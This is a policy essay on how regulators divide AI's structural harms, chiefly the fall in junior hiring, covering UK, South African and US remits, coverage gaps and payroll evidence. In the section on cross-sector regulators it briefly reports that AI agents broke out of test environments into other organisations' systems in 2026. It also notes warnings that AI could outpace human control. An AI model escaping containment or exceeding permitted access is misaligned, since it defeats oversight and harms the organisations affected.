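# Dividing AI's Structural Harms Among Sectoral Regulators

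## Structural harms and regulators' remits

Artificial intelligence (AI) can change labour markets, concentrate economic power and alter how people get their news and choose their governments, even when every system works as intended and nobody misuses one. Most countries already have labour ministries, competition authorities, and regulators of broadcasting and elections to cover these fields. One view is that each effect of AI should be assigned to the body that already covers the field. Critics worry about effects that build up from many small changes, or that begin in one field and surface in another, because no single body is responsible for watching for them. The most serious proposed example is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. How to divide responsibility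 for these effects is a practical question in Britain, which leaves most AI matters to its existing regulators, and in the United States.

Much of the disagreement turns on what sort of harm is at stake and on what the law lets each body do about it.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, most analysts sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. Accidents were harms from systems that behaved in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Misuse was unethical use of AI, most clearly when malicious, such as faking a video to disrupt an election. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus attention on the last step in a chain of causes, the careless engineer or the malicious user, and so on remedies aimed at that step, such as ethical guidelines, limits on dangerous technology and punishment of the guilty.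 They proposed complementing these categories with a structural perspective, which concerns how a technology changes everyone's incentives and surroundings.

They tell the perspectives apart by asking whether a change in one person's behaviour would have greatly reduced the chance of harm. With an accident or a case of misuse, it would have. With a structural risk, the danger stays about the same whatever any one person does. They compare it to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope matters more than the event that set the snow moving. Their examples include monopolies, if AI gives ever larger advantages to large companies, and the displacement of workers, if AI makes it more attractive to spend on machines than on wages.

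Structural harm is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives, markets or institutions, not from one system's fault or one person's misuse. Suppose many law firms, agencies and software companies each stop hiring juniors because AI systems now do their drafting, checking and routine coding. Every system works and every firm obeys employment law. Some years later, the country has too few people experienced enough for senior posts, and many graduates have started their careers late or in worse jobs. A single firm that had kept hiring trainees would have borne a cost its rivals no longer had, and would barely have changed the national number of junior posts.

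It is not yet clear whether anything like this is happening on a large scale. More than 100 experts reviewed the evidence for the latest edition of the International AI Safety Report. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), they thought it was too soon to assess the effect on jobs definitively, though early evidence suggested that junior positions in fields like writing and translation were most at risk. They discussed labour markets under systemic impacts, separately from malfunctions and malicious use.

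The boundaries of the category are loose. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which looks like an accident but has structural causes. The car detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the vehicle look bad beside its competitors. A later essay, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, accepts that structural risk overlaps with accidents and misuse, and warns that a category of risks "where structural causes are especially important" would have vague boundaries. The overlap matters little for dividing work among regulators, though. In the Uber case, a safety regulator can still give orders about the company and its vehicle. The hard cases are those like the vanishing junior posts, where nobody is doing anything that a regulator could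 order them to stop.

### Whose interest suffers

A second way of dividing AI's harms is easy to confuse with this one. Smuha's *Beyond the individual* (2021), a study of European Union law, distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. Its main example is a facial recognition system that works badly on people of colour. A person the police wrongly stop because of it suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of the harm to all such people. Societal harm goes beyond that sum, because everyone, including people no camera has scanned, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

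Zwetsloot and Dafoe classify harms by cause and Smuha by whose interests suffer, so a harm's category in one scheme does not determine its category in the other. The biased facial recognition system causes societal harm by accident. Smuha's example of psychological profiling to manipulate voters, as in the Facebook and Cambridge Analytica scandal, also causes societal harm, but through misuse. The junior posts differ in cause, since they involve neither fault nor abuse. In Smuha's scheme they look quite ordinary, because particular graduates lose out and so does a society that will need experienced workers later.

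Smuha, however, follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining harm as a *wrongful* setback to an interest. A firm that lawfully decides not to hire has probably wronged no one. If so, the disappointed graduate has suffered a setback but no individual harm, and there are no individual harms to add up into a collective one. There might still be a societal harm, but only if many blameless acts can together wrong a society. Smuha comes close to this argument when she observes that a practice may be harmful only because it is widespread and repeated, and that people feel little responsibility for a result they contributed to only slightly. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on a forum post called *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, similarly noted that calling a problem "structural", in the ordinary sense of the word, suggests that no specific person or organisation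 was in the wrong.

Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) argues in *Collective Societal Risks* that the EU's rules deal with technical risks, illegal content and individual harm but miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems. To cover such effects, "harm" has to mean a setback to people's interests, whether or not anyone did wrong. But markets set back somebody's interests every day, and few people want a regulator to be responsible for each case. Someone therefore has to make a political judgement about which setbacks deserve a response.

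### What a remit contains

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that the usual remedy for structural pressure within a country is an institution, such as an agency or a court, whose rules every competitor knows and must accept. They added that regulators tend to lack the resources and competence to do this. Regulators may also lack the authority, because a public body can act only within its remit, which is the set of subjects, duties and powers that law or government gives it.

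A regulator's subject is what it is responsible for, and the limits can be odd. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that Britain's education regulators have no explicit responsibility for the technology that schools use (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025, uncorrected oral evidence). A regulator's duties are what it must do or take into account. Duties can conflict, and Birtwistle noted that government had asked regulators to support economic growth and had in some cases legally required it. A regulator's powers are what it can do, which may include demanding documents, issuing fines and banning practices, or may be limited to giving advice.

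Most remits also require a certain event before the regulator can act. A data protection authority often starts from a complaint, and a competition authority from a proposed merger. A broadcasting regulator generally judges a programme after it has aired, and many campaign rules apply only in the period before a vote. These triggers are poorly suited to structural harms, which tend not to have a specific date or victim.

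Smuha's analysis shows how poorly a complaints system deals with structural harms. People often do not know that an AI system has affected them, which she calls the knowledge gap problem. If they do know, each person's loss may be too small to justify the expense of a challenge, which she calls the threshold problem. They may even have consented in return for something they wanted. The harm to society often appears long after the practice began, and it may have no single cause because many organisations contribute to it. The graduate in the example is in an even worse position, because she cannot complain about a vacancy that never existed.

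Smuha looks to environmental law for a way around this. It requires developers to assess a project's effects before an authority approves it. A public body, the European Environment Agency, collects independent information on the state of the environment, and members of the public can challenge official decisions without proving personal harm. Smuha would have a new or existing agency monitor AI's effects on society in the same way, though she concedes that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill. Jobs are easier to count than democracy or the rule of law, so this objection is weaker for the junior posts.

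### One field or many

A sectoral regulator is a public body responsible for one field, such as competition, broadcasting or elections. Labour ministries also belong in this group because they are responsible for one field, although they are government departments rather than independent regulators. Other bodies oversee a single subject across many fields. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, oversees the use of personal data, so it can deal with a bank, a hospital or an AI company. After AI agents broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems in 2026, the office said it was monitoring the incidents and that it regularly engaged with developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*.

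The line between the two types is not sharp. A competition authority deals with every industry but considers only the state of competition in each. The Information Commissioner also works across industries and considers only one aspect of each. Working across industries therefore does not make a regulator responsible for AI's effects as a whole.

### The coverage test

A body's name is a poor guide to whether it can deal with a given harm. The coverage test is more useful. The test is whether some body has the information to see the harm, a duty to respond, and the power to change it. The junior posts show that some of these conditions can hold without the others.

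Each firm knows only about its own hiring. Official statisticians can see the total, provided that they track the right measures. City AM's *Sunak urges rethink on taxing jobs as AI begins to reshape hiring*, an article of March 2026, described research by Anthropic that found no clear rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI. However, people aged 22 to 25 were entering those occupations at a lower rate than in the years before 2022. A ministry that watched only unemployment would have missed this change. City AM reported that former prime minister Rishi Sunak complained that official figures are often too slow to catch such shifts. It is also hard to tell from a fall in hiring alone whether AI caused it, because British employers had also slowed recruitment in response to an increase in national insurance contributions, the tax that they pay on wages.

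That tax brings in more than £100 billion a year, and Sunak argued that it weighs on firms that hire people while firms that install AI pay nothing equivalent. By changing it, the Treasury could alter the incentive for every employer at once, and a structural problem calls for a response that broad. But the Treasury has no specific duty to use taxation to protect junior posts, and ministers had by then rejected a levy on companies that replace workers with AI.

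The Information Commissioner's remit over AI depends on whether personal data is processed. A firm that uses AI to sift job applications processes personal data, so the office has both a duty and powers. But if the firm gives the work to an AI system and never advertises the post, there are no applicants and no applicants' data. A recruitment regulator might cover this case, but Birtwistle told the parliamentary committee that Britain has no regulator for employment or recruitment.

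Several bodies therefore each have part of the answer, but a single body must pass all three questions. If no existing body does, the harm falls into a regulatory gap, even when one body has the figures and another has the means to act on them.

### Why an AI institute is not the obvious home

A government's AI specialists may not have a remit that covers structural harms. Britain created an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and in February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change,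 but Birtwistle saw a narrowing from safety to security.

The institute has worked mainly on misuse and accidents under both of its names. In a written statement to Parliament ten days after the renaming, Kyle warned of malicious actors and of risks "from the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute kept to such matters because, as Kyle put it in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, its staff are scientists and not politicians, and should not be deciding what counts as bias. If that is right about bias, it is at least as true of how many junior posts an economy ought to have.

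The AI Security Institute's present scope is wider than the announcement suggests. Its research areas include "Societal Resilience", which it describes as risks that emerge when advanced AI systems come into wide use "and interact with economic and societal structures". That is close to a definition of structural harm, so the institute may well contribute information about such harms. However, its best-known method, testing models, is of limited help. A test can show that a model drafts a competent contract, but not how many law firms will stop taking trainees as a result.

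The institute lacks regulatory power. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* points out that it does not approve or ban models. It also has no authority over the firms that use them, and its access to models depends on developers' consent. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported in October 2026 that the institute sees models before release under voluntary agreements, and that Anthropic had earlier withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from all organisations outside the United States. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, said a package of government measures that month brought "no new regulatory power".

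The institute has moved closer to the centre of government. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published in July, it joined the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Its stated mission is still to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to develop and test ways of reducing them. In November Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited a letter from the institute warning that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* then set the institute two tasks, which were to publish details of new international standards and to offer companies independent evaluation of their models. Neither task requires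 the institute to respond when AI systems that work properly and are used lawfully change who gets hired.

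## The case for relying on existing regulators

Britain chose to rely on its existing regulators in March 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out its planned policy in the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers proposed to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Each regulator would apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, to its own field. The principles would have no legal force at first. Ministers rejected a new AI regulator because they expected it to cause confusion and to conflict with the work of bodies that already had the expertise.

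The UK government's page for the white paper, *AI regulation*, now labels it as the work of a previous government, but the Labour government has kept the policy of relying on existing regulators. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government still wanted to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ministers had written to 19 regulators that January to ask each to publish a plan by May, with guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, according to the government's template letter, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*. In July the government accepted a plan for financial services that kept the current approach and called for regulators to clarify their rules (MLex, *UK govt accepts call for regulators to clarify AI rules*, 2026). In September, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported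 that ministers might still take narrower measures on national security.

South Africa's draft national AI policy of 2026 makes a similar choice. Maetsa (2026), in *The CIO's case for South Africa's AI governance model*, welcomed its decision to divide AI regulation among the authorities for mining, energy, health, finance and other sectors rather than create a single AI regulator. Maetsa leads digital innovation at Sasol, an energy and chemicals company, and so writes from the perspective of a regulated company. By this account, officials studied the European Union's AI Act and decided against copying it. A new regulator would have needed a lot of money and would have started with no enforcement record and little knowledge of any industry. At the time, the government aimed to finish the policy in 2026/27, but members of parliament doubted that timetable.

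Three British regulators gave their views on the arrangement to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026. Andrew Breeze spoke for Ofcom, the communications regulator, William Malcolm for the Information Commissioner's Office, and Mary-Ann Stephenson for the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which she chairs. None of them asked for a single AI regulator, although the committee's chair said the committee was interested in the idea. Breeze said that if Parliament created a coordinating body, Ofcom would want it to delegate whatever fell within Ofcom's expertise. Stephenson thought the government should first fund the existing regulators properly.

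The case that these governments and officials make comes down to five premises:

1. The harm that AI does depends on where people use it.
2. Existing bodies know those settings.
3. They already have legal powers over them.
4. They are answerable for the trade-offs in their own fields.
5. Several bodies are safer than one, which may make mistakes or be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

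If all of these claims hold, government should assign each effect of AI to the regulator for the field where it appears. However, people who make this case are mostly thinking of faulty or misused systems. Ministers wrote in the white paper that their framework would not address every wider challenge to society, and they left out, for example, access to data and computing power. The argument may not extend to structural harms, even if it works for a biased hiring tool.

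### Harm depends on the use

Ministers gave the example of AI that looks for superficial scratches on machinery, which carries little risk even in critical infrastructure, where other uses of AI could be dangerous. They also said that a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop needs less regulation than a similar one that helps to diagnose patients.

Stephenson gave the committee the British example of facial recognition. A November 2025 Home Office report on the algorithm used with the police national database found false match rates of up to 9.9% for black women, a fault in the system that better data might reduce. But London has also seen much more live facial recognition in areas with larger minority-ethnic populations, a pattern of policing that even a flawless algorithm would not change. Stephenson described this as a question of policy, separate from the technology.

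Relying on existing regulators is difficult because many uses of AI now rest on the same few models. Ministers conceded this in their February 2024 response to consultation on the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. They imagined one general-purpose model underlying systems in both healthcare and recruitment. If that model is biased, both patients and job applicants suffer discrimination. A health regulator and an equality regulator could each deal with the results in its own field while the model remained biased.

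Similar AI models can create a danger even when none of them is faulty. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study that Microsoft helped to fund, discusses AI agents, which are systems that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal. If many firms use agents with similar underlying models and training data, the agents may settle on the same strategy without any collusion between the firms. An inspector who looks at one firm at a time will not find this danger, because it comes from the similarity between the firms' uses of AI.

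Ministers still thought that context determines the risk of the large majority of AI systems. They considered adding new duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models and leaving everything else to existing regulators. That seems a reasonable answer to the shared flaw, because it corrects the policy for those models without abandoning it for the rest.

Structural harms are harder to assign to existing regulators. A contract-drafting tool does no harm in any particular law firm, and the damage appears only in the falling national total of junior posts. A defender of existing regulators can answer that the labour market is itself a setting, with a ministry responsible for it. That answer is good as long as the effect stays in the labour market.

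### Knowledge of the setting

Maetsa points out that South Africa's mine inspectors already understand what happens if an AI system for monitoring seismic activity fails silently underground, and why this is worse than a shopping website recommending the wrong shoes. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023), an academic assessment of the British white paper, gave the policy qualified support for a similar reason, which was that existing regulators could fit their rules to the context.

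Local knowledge would probably have helped in another case that Stephenson described. HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, tried to identify people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. She said that in 63% of the cases, the claimants had not left permanently. Some might have flown out and returned over the land border between the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland, and others had never taken their flights. Someone familiar with that border could have warned the agency that travel records would be misleading.

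But Stephenson told this story as an example of a field with too little regulation. She contrasted social security with healthcare, where the EHRC can work through well-established regulators. Britain also has no regulator for recruitment, as Birtwistle told the same committee. The premise therefore describes some fields much better than others, and the policy is weakest where nobody has built up the knowledge.

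Even a good mine inspector may know little about AI models. Reed and colleagues explain that the relevant knowledge is split across AI's supply chain. A developer knows a model's weaknesses but not what its customers will do with it, and the customers may never learn of those weaknesses, perhaps because the developer keeps them confidential. Some risks come from combining several companies' technology, and nobody knows of them until the system is running. A regulator who can question only the customer will miss many of the risks the customer doesn't know about.

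Existing regulators can learn about AI, though. Breeze said Ofcom employed about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. He also said it worked regularly with the AI Security Institute, which is useful because Ofcom has no powers of its own over developers' models. A central AI regulator would have to learn about mines, banks and hospitals, which looks like the larger task. However, the white paper acknowledged that some regulators had limited capacity and little access to AI expertise, and even one new technology may be too much for a small body to learn.

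Detecting structural harms requires a different kind of knowledge. Spotting a national fall in junior posts, for example, takes statistics that a regulator may have no reason to collect, even if it knows the legal profession and language models well.

### Powers already in law

Companies that use AI are already subject to laws that Parliament wrote for other purposes. In a hypothetical example from the white paper, an insurer that sets its prices with an algorithm could be subject to data protection, equality and consumer law, as well as financial services rules. Stephenson described a case in which the Equality and Human Rights Commission supported an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. Malcolm said new legislation would let the Information Commissioner's Office demand technical reports and compel witnesses.

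European regulators have already enforced such laws firmly. According to Reed and colleagues, the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that it had not broken the law, because no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument and held the tax authority responsible for using the system. In March 2023, the Italian data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT. Existing regulators can therefore sometimes act against a developer as well as the organisations that use its product.

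The Italian order came after millions of people could already use ChatGPT. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, which no developed country would leave without a specific regulator. She asked the three witnesses whether it was true that none of them could approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. Stephenson confirmed this for the EHRC. Malcolm said that organisations must consult his office about high-risk uses of personal data but that it had "no veto as such". The transcript records no answer from Breeze, but Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that Ofcom also lacked the power. Breeze had earlier said that Ofcom's powers over AI were "at the deployment and use-case level".

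Regulating how AI is used can also put responsibility on the wrong company. In their 2024 response, ministers described a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool. The tool's maker built it on a model that a foreign developer had trained on biased employment records. If a rejected applicant sues, the accountancy firm will commonly be liable, although it is the least able of the three companies to find or correct the bias.

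Breeze answered Chakrabarti by asking whether AI is more like medicine or electricity. He said governments usually regulate a general-purpose technology within the sectors where its effects are strongest, rather than directly. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, made a similar argument three weeks later in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said most British regimes check compliance after release, while the AI Security Institute examines models beforehand. But the institute relies on developers' consent, so its tests are a weak substitute for a licence.

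A better reply is that Parliament could give the missing veto to an existing body, so its absence has little to do with how many regulators there are. Some regulators evidently have such powers already, because the January letters asked regulators to adapt their approval processes to AI products that change after approval.

A licensing authority's veto over AI models would do little about structural harms. A model that drafts sound contracts would pass any sensible safety test, and changing its effect on hiring would require a power, such as the Treasury's power to tax, that can influence many firms' lawful choices. The bodies that enforce rules on AI products generally lack such a power, and a licensing authority would lack it too.

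### Trade-offs within a field and between fields

Regulators weigh competing benefits against each other. Breeze described the age checks that Ofcom requires of pornography sites and some social media services. Reliable checks protect children but oblige people to share personal data, so Ofcom works on them with the Information Commissioner's Office. Ofcom has also declined to rush into restricting virtual private networks, which children can use to avoid the checks but which also protect privacy. In the white paper, ministers wanted regulators to consider the benefits lost by not using AI as well, for instance where it could make heavy industry safer. A body concerned only with AI's risks might be tempted to overlook those benefits.

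Critics of these decisions know whom to blame. Members of both Houses could summon Ofcom and ask why it chose one balance over another.

Accountability is less clear when the gain is in one field and the loss in another. Rapid adoption of AI might raise output while reducing the number of junior posts and cutting national insurance revenue. A different body may be answerable for each of these effects, but none has to defend the combined result.

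At Narayan's hearing, Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked whether the government had completed an analysis of the gaps in AI regulation. Narayan said he had seen no single study of that kind, and that his department looked for gaps one harm at a time, through regular reviews of its regulatory regimes and conversations with the public. He could not tell her whether regulators outside his department had reviewed their own gaps, but he offered to find out. Onwurah replied that this was part of the problem, since AI affects every department.

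Defenders of existing regulators can argue that choices between jobs, growth and tax revenue belong to ministers and Parliament. An AI regulator that made them would be taking political decisions without having been elected, much the same objection Kyle raised to scientists deciding what counts as bias. Defenders seem right about who should choose. But ministers can choose only if someone brings the choice to them, and regulators that report on their own fields may never do so. The white paper addressed this problem with plans for central functions inside government to watch for risks that crossed regulators' remits.

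### Landau and the value of redundancy

In a 1969 article on redundancy, duplication and overlap in government, the political scientist Martin Landau argued that giving two agencies the same task can make government more reliable. Administrative reformers have long regarded such duplication as a waste of money. Landau borrowed his argument from engineering. A car with two separate braking circuits can stop even if one fails, so its brakes are more reliable than either circuit alone. Landau thought the American constitution worked in a similar way, with its two legislative chambers, separate branches and federal structure.

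Suppose that each regulator has a probability *p* of missing a certain harm, and that their failures are independent. If *n* regulators all watch for the harm, the probability that they all miss it is *pⁿ*. For three regulators that each have a 20% chance of missing the harm, this is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Landau's argument, however, supports overlap rather than a division of labour. If the three regulators each take a separate field, only one of them watches for any given harm, and the chance of missing it goes back up to 20%. A single AI regulator that was equally fallible would do no worse. Separation does reduce the risk of losing all three fields at once, for example through capture. If a company has a 20% chance of capturing any regulator it faces, that is also its chance of capturing all three fields under a single regulator. With three independent regulators, the chance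 is 0.8%. However, the company is more likely to capture at least one of the three, and the average number of fields lost is the same.

In both Britain and South Africa, some regulators' responsibilities overlap. Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office were working together in early 2026 on Grok, the AI system on the social network X. Maetsa gives the example of an AI system that controls combustion at an energy plant, which would concern the energy regulator, the department that enforces air-quality rules and workplace safety regulators. Each might catch something the others missed.

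Yet in the white paper, ministers treated duplicate requirements as a burden on business, especially small firms, and promised to reduce them. Their concern was reasonable, because mistaken refusals also become more likely when several bodies can each stop a product. But if ministers remove the overlap to save firms money, they cannot rely on it to catch harms.

The regulators' failures may not be independent either. The same government influences many of their budgets and has asked 19 of them to support AI-powered innovation. If that pressure makes one regulator too lenient, it will probably make others too lenient too. The formula is least reassuring for a harm that no regulator has a duty to look for, as with the junior posts. Each regulator is then almost certain to miss it, so *p* is close to 1 and adding regulators does little to reduce *pⁿ*.

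### Money and the division of work

Stephenson told the committee that the EHRC's budget was set in 2012 at £17.1 million, then the minimum it needed to perform its legal functions. The budget had not changed since, and she expected only a small cost-of-living increase in the coming year. She called this a 35% cut over ten years, presumably after inflation. Meanwhile, the EHRC had taken on new work, such as reporting on the gender pay gap. The government had said it would discuss regulators' future needs with them before its spending review, but she said it had no such conversation with the EHRC.

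Underfunding is a serious weakness in a policy that depends on existing bodies. Computer Weekly counted at least 13 British regulators with remits that involve AI, and some of them may be as stretched as the EHRC. More money would pay for technical staff, joint work between regulators, and more cases like the Uber Eats driver's, which he could not have afforded to bring himself. But a single AI regulator would have the same weakness if its budget stayed the same for more than a decade.

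An objection to dividing AI's harms among regulators has to hold even when every regulator has enough money. Ofcom is a useful test because Breeze said it had the resources to keep up with AI. Ofcom still found that some chatbots and image generators were at the edge of its online safety remit or outside it, which a larger budget would not have changed. Ministers responded, after noticing a specific risk from one kind of product, by seeking a power to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Existing regulators can therefore take on new subjects without anyone creating a new body.

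The chair of the committee asked Breeze whether the three regulators left anything uncovered. "Nothing immediately springs to mind," he said, apart from such borderline products. As he pointed out, the other two bodies do cover the whole economy, but one deals only with personal data and the other only with equality and human rights. The disappearing junior posts seem to fall outside both remits, and doubling both budgets would not give either body a duty to count them.

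## What labour ministries can see and change

Labour ministries routinely count jobs, so they should have a better chance than Ofcom or the Information Commissioner of passing the coverage test for the disappearing junior posts. They have more information, but most of it comes from systems that governments built to track unemployment and mass layoffs, and those systems are poor at showing jobs that employers never offered.

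### What official figures show, and when

The Current Population Survey collects data on work from US households every month. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tried to use it to follow young workers in particular occupations, but the sample contained too few of them for a clear result. The American Community Survey has a larger sample, but its results take longer to appear. In August 2026 they could use its figures only up to 2024, and the Census Bureau had revised its population estimates for that year so much that it advised users to compare percentages rather than totals.

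Two counts of employment in Britain differ on whether it rose or fell between late 2024 and early 2026. Economists at the London School of Economics used tax records, which showed 133,000 fewer people in work. Official statistics showed 377,000 more, according to Sharma in *AI is boosting UK productivity, but it's coming at a cost*.

Vacancies can give an earlier warning, because an employer may stop advertising long before its headcount falls. Bank of England staff compared occupations by their exposure to AI, roughly how much of the work AI could do. Over three years, vacancies fell by 15% in the most exposed occupations, 10% in those with medium exposure and 6% in the least exposed, according to The Straits Times' *AI is boosting UK productivity and harming jobs, says Bank of England*. The fall in the least exposed occupations suggests that something besides AI was also holding back recruitment.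 Vacancy counts may also overstate hiring, because research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests that AI leads employers to post more jobs they have little intention of filling.

Officials receive notice of mass layoffs before they happen. In New York, employers must usually give 90 days' notice (Gutstein and Uddin, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, 2025). Since March 2025, the state's form has also included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and employers that tick it must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices over the following year, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, which both use AI in their businesses. A spokesperson for the state's labour department confirmed to Bloomberg Law that none of the companies attributed their layoffs to technology (*AI-Related Layoffs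 Test New York’s Ability to Track Job Losses*, 2026).

AI may have played no part in any of those layoffs. But employers answer the question about themselves, and a company may not want to announce that it has replaced people with software. It may also not know how many of the jobs it would have cut anyway. Employers don't have to file the form for small layoffs. According to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*, a New York employer with at least 50 full-time staff must give notice if it lays off 25 of them and they make up a third of the workforce at one site, or if it lays off 250 in total. The form also misses cuts in hiring, such as when a law firm stops taking on four trainees a year.

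### Evidence from payrolls

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a better source in the private sector. ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that employ more than 26 million American workers, gave them anonymous monthly records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, so that companies joining or leaving ADP would not distort the totals. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks were to automation by a language model, and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release.

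The researchers found no sign of mass displacement. Employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group it rose by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace, compared with a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

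The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. New York's form could therefore have missed the change completely even if every employer had answered it accurately.

The gap in young workers' employment growth between the occupations most and least exposed to AI is about 18 percentage points, but it shrinks to 9 once Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The effect of the adjustment is hard to interpret because AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case education is part of how AI affects hiring rather than a rival explanation. Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic, so some of the later fall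 was a return to normal, though their relative position is now about 17 points below its pre-pandemic level.

ADP's clients also do not represent the whole economy. The American Community Survey shows a gap of only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, too small to distinguish from zero, while ADP's data show 13. But the two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where most of the junior jobs in question are.

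### The remote-work explanation

Working from home makes it harder to supervise and teach beginners, so it might also lead employers to prefer experienced staff. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that many researchers have mistaken this effect for the effect of AI, because the jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones most exposed to AI. Rankings of occupations by suitability for home working and by exposure to AI have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

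Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Fortune (2026) reported that entry-level hiring had fallen by between 14% and 29%, depending on the country, while senior hiring had risen. AI and remote work seemed to explain the shift about equally well when considered separately. When Lambert and Schindler included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that, relative to hires of carpenters, remote work had shifted about one in 20 new hires of financial analysts from junior to senior by 2025. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that Joshua Mask, an economist at the university, also found no consistent negative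 effects in occupations exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a similar test on their payroll data, but allowing for remote work reduced their 18-point gap only to about 15. They also found that the declines came mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to help with them, a pattern remote work would not obviously explain. They suspect the two studies disagree because they use different data. ADP records who is on the payroll, while Lambert and Schindler rely on online career profiles and advertisements.

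Payroll records are probably the better evidence of who has a job, and these run to the middle of 2026. But they cover only one company's clients in one country, while Lambert and Schindler's evidence comes from four countries. A ministry could read both studies and reasonably conclude that AI is one of several causes and that the size of its effect is unknown. A British ministry would also have to consider the rise in national insurance.

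The right remedy depends on the cause. If remote work is to blame, employers can reorganise hybrid work around training and mentoring. University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* describes remote work as a much more manageable problem than displacement by AI. A government that guessed wrong might promote mentoring while AI continued to displace workers, or tax software when the problem was supervision. Even without knowing which study is right, it could still help young people who cannot find a first job.

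### New units to study AI and work

In January 2026 the British government launched an AI and the Future of Work Unit in its technology department to monitor AI's effects on jobs and advise when new policies were needed. A panel of experts from business and trade unions was to support the unit (Markson, 2026, *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*). The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), published the same day, acknowledged that there was not yet clear evidence on many of the most important policy questions.

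The unit soon became part of the AI Economics Institute, which the Treasury and the technology department set up jointly in June under Simon Johnson, a Nobel prize-winning economist. Its staff are civil servants and outside researchers. More than 20 large companies agreed to share data on how they use AI at work, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft promised to collaborate, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026). Johnson has since described a plan to link data from companies and AI developers with tax records, which would let researchers see which jobs were disappearing and which were new (HeadTopics, *UK AI Economics Institute Links Corporate Data with Tax Records*). If the plan works, it will give Britain much of the information that surveys and layoff notices lack. But the government says the institute "is not a policy-setting body".

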